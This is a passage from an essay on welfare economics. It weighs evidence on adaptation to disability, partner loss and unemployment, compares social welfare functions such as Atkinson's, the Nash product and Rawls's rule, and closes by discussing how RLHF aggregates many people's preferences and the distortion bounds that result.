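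Patients' wishes about death are harder to interpret. Only four of the 59 who answered Bruno's question about euthanasia wanted it, though it was illegal in France. But 58% did not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, including half of the happy group. They may have seen little value in living longer, or feared surviving with even more brain damage.

About 70% of the patients in the survey had regained some movement in their limbs, and 55% had regained some speech. Most had also kept the good that the planner's town loses, since 64% had a partner and 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships. The survey is therefore evidence that people can live well with very little movement, but it doesn't show that they can live well without friends.

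### How much people recover after becoming disabled

Panel surveys avoid some of these problems because they include people before they become disabled. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, point out that the paralyzed accident victims in a small 1978 study were less satisfied than the control group, although psychologists often cite the study as proof that such victims end up as happy as anyone else.

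In British and German panels, the psychologist Richard Lucas found almost no recovery in life satisfaction after disability. A review of his work, quoted by Econlib, reports that people certified as 100% disabled were 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied with life than before. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, that drop would take someone from the middle of the population to about the bottom 12%.

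Oswald and Powdthavee used the same two panels and found partial recovery. The table shows their British estimates, in points on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone in the disabled groups was unable to work. Those with a severe disability also couldn't do at least one everyday activity, such as dressing or climbing stairs.

| Method and sample | Disability | Loss at first | Loss after three years | Recovery |
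|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects | Moderate | 0.63 | 0.77 | None |
| Random effects | Severe | 0.96 | 1.06 | None |
| Fixed effects | Moderate | 0.41 | 0.20 | 52% |
| Fixed effects | Severe | 0.60 | 0.41 | 32% |
| Fixed effects, people in every wave | Moderate | 0.35 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Fixed effects, people in every wave | Severe | 0.64 | 0.23 | 64% |

A fixed-effects estimate compares each person only with themselves in other years, whereas a random-effects estimate also compares different people. People who became disabled were less satisfied than average even before their disability. If those who have been disabled for a long time were never very satisfied, comparing them with other people can make it look as if their satisfaction failed to recover.

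Oswald and Powdthavee think this probably explains their disagreement with Lucas, whose method is closer to random effects. But they also found adaptation when they applied such a method to the German data, and they say they couldn't resolve all the differences.

Their raw data contain little information about lasting losses. Only 61 people became disabled, stayed disabled for the next two years and answered every survey. Their average satisfaction fell from about 4.8 to 3.7, then rose to 4.1, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Ten people in the survey had become disabled through an accident. Their satisfaction fell by nearly two points, then regained slightly more than half of that.

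In *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being* (2018), Jones, Mavromaras and colleagues followed about 12,600 working-age Australians over 13 years, some of whom became disabled. People whose disability lasted only one year recovered quickly and completely. Those with severe and chronic disabilities showed little sign of recovery even after ten years. This study too allowed for stable differences between people, so using that method doesn't guarantee a finding of adaptation.

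One reason the losses last may be that many disabilities get worse. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter, notes that many of the people Lucas studied were older adults whose health may have been in general decline. Someone who adapts to each stage of an illness but then reaches a worse one will look in the data like someone who never adapts.

Even without any recovery, these losses are much smaller than strict complementarity implies. Severely disabled people in the British panel rated their lives 4.05 on average, almost exactly the middle of the scale, compared with 5.28 for people without a disability. Disability also reduces satisfaction with income and social life, so poor health itself accounts for only part of that gap. But few of these people had lost their health as completely as the locked-in patients had lost movement.

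### Living without a partner or a job

The best comparable data on relationships are about partners. Replication Index divides participants in the German panel by whether they had a partner in 2008, 2012 and 2016.

| Partner in 2008 | 2012 | 2016 | Average life satisfaction (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 7.27 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 7.30 |
| No | No | Yes | 7.31 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6.36 |
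| Yes | No | No | 6.71 |
| No | No | No | 6.70 |

People who found a partner were as satisfied as those who had always had one. People who lost a partner were least satisfied soon afterward, and those who had been alone for longer were about as satisfied as people who had never had a partner during the study. People seem to recover from the separation but not from the lack of a partner. Couples' higher household income explains only about 0.1 of the half-point gap in satisfaction.

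These averages are for a group in which most people want a partner. Of the participants, 87% rated partnership as important in all three years, and only 2% consistently rated it as unimportant. The averages also show only the effect of lacking one relationship. Someone without a partner can turn to friends, parents or children, who are probably the closest substitutes. In the earlier example with groups of attributes, losing friends did little harm while people still had their families, but losing both was disastrous. A half-point loss for people without a partner is compatible with either a modest or an enormous loss for people without anyone. To find out which, researchers would have to follow people who lost nearly all their relationships but kept their health and income.

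People don't get used to unemployment either. According to Replication Index, their satisfaction stays low until they find work and then largely recovers. In the German data, most of the loss comes from lower satisfaction with income, which suggests that people miss what the job paid for more than the job itself. A planner who forgot about jobs but gave everyone an income would therefore probably do less harm than the raw figures imply.

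### Whether other goods still help

Under the minimum rule, extra money does nothing for a person whose scarcest good is health. If money and health are substitutes, money may matter even more to someone who is ill. Researchers can therefore learn about complementarity by testing whether people who have lost one good still benefit from others.

Studies of money and disability have had mixed results. Oswald and Powdthavee found no statistically significant interaction between income and disability. This is weak evidence that the two don't interact, because income had so little effect on satisfaction in their fixed-effects estimates that a difference between groups would be hard to detect. They cite a study by Smith and colleagues of adults approaching retirement, which found that wealth can reduce the harm of becoming disabled, as we would expect if money can partly replace health.

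Research on spinal cord injuries has similar results. Replication Index reports that people paralyzed from the neck down are about as satisfied as people paralyzed only in the lower body, and that the strongest predictors of satisfaction are having enough money and feeling healthy. So money apparently still matters to people who have lost most of their movement.

In the locked-in survey, however, the happy and unhappy groups didn't differ in income or in whether they lived with a partner, but they did differ in how many had recovered some speech. This is only weak evidence that nothing else helps until a person can communicate, because the unhappy group had just 18 people and the survey could have missed even a large benefit of money or a partner. The minimum rule also can't explain why most of the patients were happy.

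Personality also affects how well people adapt. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) studied 307 people who became disabled. Four years later, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied than moderately disagreeable ones. Some of the townspeople may therefore cope much better than others with the same loss, as one group of locked-in patients did compared with the other.

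### Adapting to a loss or forgetting what was lost

People may report being satisfied again after a loss for at least three reasons. They may have replaced the missing good with others, for example by spending more time with friends when they can no longer play sports. They may have come to want different things. Or they may feel no better but use the rating scale differently, so that a 7 now means "good for someone in my condition". Only the first is the kind of substitution that matters for the shape of utility.

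Bruno and colleagues tried to avoid the third problem by tying their scale to each patient's own best and worst memories. This doesn't remove the problem completely, because a patient's worst period may have been the first months after the stroke, and anyone would probably rate their present life well above that.

Oswald and Powdthavee argue that disabled people can't simply be rescaling their answers, because they still report lower satisfaction than before. That rules out complete rescaling, but partial rescaling could still explain some of the apparent recovery. A questionnaire about psychological distress also showed a recovery, which makes it less likely that rescaling explains all of it. Another study they cite recorded the moods of kidney patients on dialysis during their daily lives, which avoids the question of what counts as a satisfying life. It found little evidence that the patients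 were less happy than healthy people.

Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, followed 9,543 people in Britain who developed a lasting illness or disability. Their life satisfaction recovered more than their ratings of their own health did. This fits substitution, since people seem to know that their health is still poor but find satisfaction elsewhere. A change in what they want from life could also explain the result.

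Evidence from people born with a disability suggests that such changes matter. Replication Index describes a study by Bogart, who found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with life than people who acquired one later. Whether they had ever lived without the disability made more difference than how many years they had had it. According to the chapter, this is because people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, while others have to give up an idea they already had.

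If the same is true of friendship, life-satisfaction surveys would get worse at detecting the planner's mistake over time. The first generation would miss their friends, but their grandchildren might never have had a close friend and might report being perfectly satisfied. A survey can't show whether the loss has really shrunk by then, because that depends on whether true utility is fixed or follows what people come to want.

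Ratings of satisfaction with life as a whole can also fail to reflect a good that people clearly value. In a randomized experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, very poor families living in shacks made of materials such as cardboard and tin received prefabricated houses. They remained more satisfied with their housing, but their satisfaction with their quality of life had returned to its old level within about 28 months. Few people would conclude that the families would be just as well off back in the shacks.

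### When everyone loses the good at once

Like the people who put a price on giving up email, everyone in these studies lost something that others still had, but here those others often supplied part of what was missing. Many locked-in patients can live happily with their loss. Nearly all of the patients depend on others for everyday tasks. Someone feeds them, moves them and spells out their words letter by letter, so they still have food even though they can't get it for themselves. If everybody in the planner's town developed the syndrome on the same day, nobody could provide this care, and the whole town would soon be dead.

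Unlike food, friendship can't be supplied by an outsider who doesn't become a friend, but the same problem arises in a milder form. A person who loses all their friends today can join a choir, or rely on a sister whose own friends keep her cheerful. In the planner's town, the choir is gone and the sister works late. So the number of people who cope well with being alone in an ordinary town may be a poor guide to how many would cope there.

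Lacking a good could also hurt less if everyone lacked it. Being single or out of work may be painful partly because other people have partners and jobs. Replication Index finds that unemployed people's lower sense of their own status contributes to their dissatisfaction. If everyone lost their job, the loss of status might disappear, but the loss of income would remain.

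## Leaving out people instead of attributes

An objective can leave out people as well as things that everyone values. A town planner who works from the electoral register, for instance, overlooks the farm workers who come for the harvest. Neth points out that the attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can stand for different people's well-being, as long as there is a correct way to compare one person's well-being with another's. The theorem about floors then implies that if voters and farm workers compete for the same resources, a planner who maximizes the voters' well-being pushes the farm workers' well-being as low as it can go. Unlike friendship, though, farm workers can strike or leave, which may raise the floor.

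The value lost by leaving people out of an objective depends on the social welfare function, the rule that combines many people's well-being into one measure of how good a state of the world is.

### Ten people who share a fixed total

The economist Anthony Atkinson introduced a widely used family of these rules in 1970. If c is the amount a person has, social welfare is the sum over everyone of

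c^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε)

or of log c when ε is 1. Here ε is not the error of a proxy but inequality aversion. When a person's c rises by 1%, the social value of giving that person a little more falls by ε percent.

If ε is 0, welfare is the sum of everyone's amounts. If ε is 1, the formula ranks states by the product of those amounts, which economists call the Nash product. As ε grows without limit, only the worst-off person's amount matters.

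Suppose ten people share ten units, and an equal split would give them one each. The planner forgets one person, who gets nothing, and the other nine get 1.11 each. The kept fraction is the amount that, if everyone got it, would be just as good as this split. For ε below 1, it is 0.9^(ε/(1 − ε)).

| ε | Kept fraction if the tenth person gets nothing | Kept fraction if the tenth person gets 1% of an equal share |
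|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Very large (worst off) | 0 | 0.01 |

Leaving out an attribute that took a tenth of the town's resources gave the same numbers, because Atkinson's function ranks states the same way as CES utility with equal weights. The exponent is 1 − ε in Atkinson's function and 1 − 1/σ in CES utility, so σ = 1/ε. For example, an inequality aversion (ε) of 0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.

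However, σ has a different meaning when the objective leaves out people. For attributes, it describes how well more comfort makes up for less friendship in somebody's life. When the nine get an extra 0.11 units each, nothing compensates the tenth person. Here σ describes how far gains to some people can justify a loss to someone else, which is an ethical judgment.

As with attributes, the share left out makes no difference once ε is 1 or more, but it matters a lot when ε is just below 1. At ε = 0.9, the kept fraction is 0.2% when the objective leaves out half the people and 99% when it leaves out one in a thousand.

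### Concave in income or concave in well-being

The units in this example could be income or well-being. If they are income, even a planner who simply adds up well-being should care about inequality, because an extra £1,000 usually helps a poor person more than a rich one. A planner might also give extra weight to the well-being of people whose lives are going badly, a view called prioritarianism. Freeman and Groom's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) separates these two sources of curvature and notes that the usual formula in British government appraisal contains only the first.

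Suppose well-being is the square root of income. A planner who adds up well-being then has an ε of 0.5 for income, and forgetting the tenth person leaves a kept fraction of 90%. A prioritarian planner might take the square root of each person's well-being before adding. This is the same as adding fourth roots of income, so ε is 0.75 and the kept fraction is 73%. The two planners agree about how income affects well-being but disagree about ethics. From an ε for income alone, we can't tell how much of it comes from the effect of income on well-being and how much from the planner's ethics.

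The difference matters because people whom an objective ignores may lose much more than income. If the farm workers also lose their health and freedom, the relevant curve is the one over well-being. The town loses at most what the farm workers lose under a plain sum of well-being, since the voters are no worse off, but it can lose much more under a prioritarian rule.

### Estimates of inequality aversion

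Economists have several ways to measure ε. The simplest is the leaky bucket, which Arthur Okun proposed in 1975. Suppose a government can take $1 from someone with an income of $5,000 and give it to someone with $1,000, but some of the money leaks away. The transfer is worthwhile if at least 45 cents arrive when ε is 0.5, 20 cents when ε is 1, or 4 cents when ε is 2. Other researchers ask people whether they would choose a richer society or a more equal one for an imaginary grandchild. Others calculate which ε would justify a country's actual tax rates.

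Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2024), in *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, collected 435 estimates from 24 studies. Where people judged a whole country's income distribution or tax system, most estimates lie between 1 and 2. Where one identifiable person or country gives money to another, ε is usually below 1. For example, donors lost 89% to 94% of their money when they funded schools in Zambia, which implies values between 0.52 and 0.74. (If the donors knew about the losses and would have put up with even larger ones, their true ε is higher. If they didn't know, the figures tell us little.)

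Del Campo and colleagues suggest that people dislike imposing a loss on someone they can identify and may care more about inequality at home than abroad. However, one study of the worldwide income distribution found values of 2 to 3, perhaps because it didn't single out anyone as a donor.

These estimates fall on both sides of 1, the value at which leaving one person with nothing becomes a total loss. But they have the same weakness as data on small trades between comfort and friendship. They come mostly from comparisons between people who all have some income, so any conclusion about people with none comes from extrapolating the formula. Someone who accepts an ε of 1.5 in a question about taxes hasn't agreed that one destitute person makes a country's prosperity worthless.

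Another problem with estimates based on policies is that they assume existing taxes and aid reflect what people think is right, which Del Campo and colleagues call a "heroic assumption" from a philosophical point of view. Survey answers can also mix ethics with caution if respondents imagine living in one of the societies themselves. Arguments from principle don't settle the value of ε either. Under one principle, it is always an improvement if a rich person loses some percentage of their consumption and a poor person gains the same percentage. This requires an ε above 2, and a weaker version requires only 1 or more.

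Governments have to pick a number anyway. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British guide to appraising public spending, gives each group's gains and losses a weight of

(national median income / group's median income)^1.3

A pound for a group with half the national median income then counts as £2.46, and a pound for a group with twice the median as 41p. HM Treasury justifies the weights by the diminishing value of extra income to the person who gets it, so 1.3 isn't an estimate of how much priority the badly off deserve. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review commissioned by the Treasury, gives a plausible range of 1 to 1.5 for the exponent and recommends 1.25. The U.S. government adopted guidance with a similar formula and an exponent of 1.4 in 2023, but rescinded it in February 2025 (*Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory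 Analysis*, 2025).

### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. He assumed that the planner and every townsperson have preferences among gambles that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every townsperson is. He proved that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the townspeople's utilities.

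The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so the farm workers' weight could be zero. To rule that out, we must also assume that the planner prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Equal weights require a further assumption of impartiality.

One drawback of rejecting the sum is that it can mean overruling a preference everyone shares. Suppose each of the ten people can either have a well-being of 0.4 for certain or toss a coin for 1 or 0. If the well-being scale is based on their choices between gambles, all ten prefer the toss, because its expected well-being is 0.5. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of well-being gets 0.63 per person from the certain option and an average of 0.5 from the toss, and so chooses the certain option.

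Prioritarians can accept this. Some people will probably end up with nothing after the toss, and a planner may care about them even though they agreed to the gamble. The economist Amartya Sen also questioned whether Harsanyi's utilities measure well-being at all. If choices between gambles reflect caution as well as how good a life is, the theorem supports adding up people's utilities, but the total may not measure well-being.

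Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected in 1967 that the sum leaves out fairness. If two people need the same indivisible good equally, the sum is the same whether the planner gives it to one or tosses a coin. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a chance. By that standard, a planner who leaves someone out also wrongs that person by never giving them a chance.

John Rawls went further in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that people who didn't know what place they would have in society would want its inequalities to benefit the worst off as much as possible. He meant the worst off in goods such as income and opportunities, not in well-being. Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment to defend maximizing average utility, and thought that nobody would choose as cautiously as Rawls supposed. Taken literally, the worst-off rule ranks a town where all ten people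 have 1.01 units above one where nine have 100 and the tenth has 1.

### One person's zero

The Nash product, which seems like a compromise between the sum and the worst-off rule, is zero if one of the ten people has nothing, whether the other nine are flourishing or destitute. A planner who can't save the tenth person would therefore have no reason to help the rest. The same would be true in a country of millions if one person couldn't be raised above zero.

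Yet under the product, leaving someone with a share just above zero counts as a very small loss. If one person in a million has a millionth of an equal share, the equivalent loss is only about 0.001% of the total. It is hard to think of an ethical reason why the difference between a millionth and nothing should matter so much more than anything else.

This also makes the choice of zero point crucial. Suppose the amounts in the example are levels of well-being, and we add one unit to everyone's score, so that zero now describes a life worse than the tenth person's. In an equal town, everyone now scores 2. In the planner's town, the tenth person scores 1 and the others score 2.11. Judged by the product, the planner's town is as good as one where everyone scores 1.96, or 0.96 on the old scale. The loss has fallen from 100% to 4%, although nobody's life has changed. If scores can be negative,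 the product no longer works as a measure, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

Neither the sum nor the worst-off rule has this problem when the population is fixed. But the sum, unlike the product, requires one person's unit of well-being to be comparable with another's. Doubling all of one person's scores doubles the product in every state, so the ranking stays the same.

Nash introduced the product to solve bargaining problems, where the situation supplies the zero point, which is what each party would have without a deal. His solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that point. Neth relies on this idea when he compares omitted attributes to bargainers whom the proxy doesn't represent. Nash's solution gives every party something if a deal can benefit them all, whereas maximizing a plain sum can leave some with nothing. For example, if a farm worker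 always needs two units of resources to gain as much well-being as a voter gets from one, the sum is highest when the voters get everything. So the comparison with bargaining is most persuasive to people who already reject a plain sum.

A bargain does not treat people equally either. If a landowner and a farm worker divide ten units, and without a deal the landowner would have four and the worker none, Nash's solution gives the landowner seven and the worker three.

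### Training AI systems on many people's preferences

Developers of AI models also have to combine many people's preferences, often without choosing a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train one reward model on all the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if the people are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model follows an implicit aggregation rule and not society's preferences. Developers could instead estimate each group's preferences separately, but *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) observes that they then have to decide how to combine the groups' preferences.

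Suppose 90% of users want response A and 10% want response B, and each user values their preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. The table shows what happens if the model must give everyone A equally often.

| Rule | How often the model gives A | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Nash product | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Worst off | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

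According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues studied training under all three rules. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes applying the worst-off rule to groups of users, so that a single model doesn't neglect minorities.

Even developers who want the plain average may not get it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user prefers one response to another with probability

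1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in utility))

The higher β is, the more reliably users pick the response they value more. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many users there are.

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 76% |
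| 5 | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.00 | 20% |

The loss occurs because comparisons reveal little about how strongly people feel. Suppose a fifth of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining users value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With a β of 5, the minority picks A over another response 99% of the time and the majority does so 38% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Every other response also wins about half, so the data don't distinguish A from the others, although its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. A developer who counted everyone equally could easily choose a response that gives the minority nothing.

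RLHF can also fail the majority. Developers usually keep a model close to its original behavior during training. Suppose the original model almost never gives response C, so training can only choose between responses A and B. Suppose also that 2.5% of users value B at 1 and the other two responses at 0, while the rest value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. A's average utility is nearly eight times B's. But if nearly all the comparisons involve C, B looks slightly better, because it beats C 3.1% of the time and A beats C only 3.0%. RLHF then trains the model to give B, which is worthless to 97.5% of users. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

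An alternative, Nash learning, looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. The name refers to Nash's work on games, not to the Nash product. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion in the table even when the model must stay close to its original behavior. These distortions are worst cases for a simplified model of users, and they don't measure how much average utility today's AI systems lose.

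Much of the conflict disappears if the model can give different people different answers. In the example with 90% and 10%, a model that recognized each user's group could give everyone a utility of 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

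Tailoring an answer to one user takes little away from another, unlike dividing ten units of resources. But the developers must list the groups before training. A minority they didn't think of gets at most the guarantee for users as a whole, and people affected by the model who never use it aren't counted.
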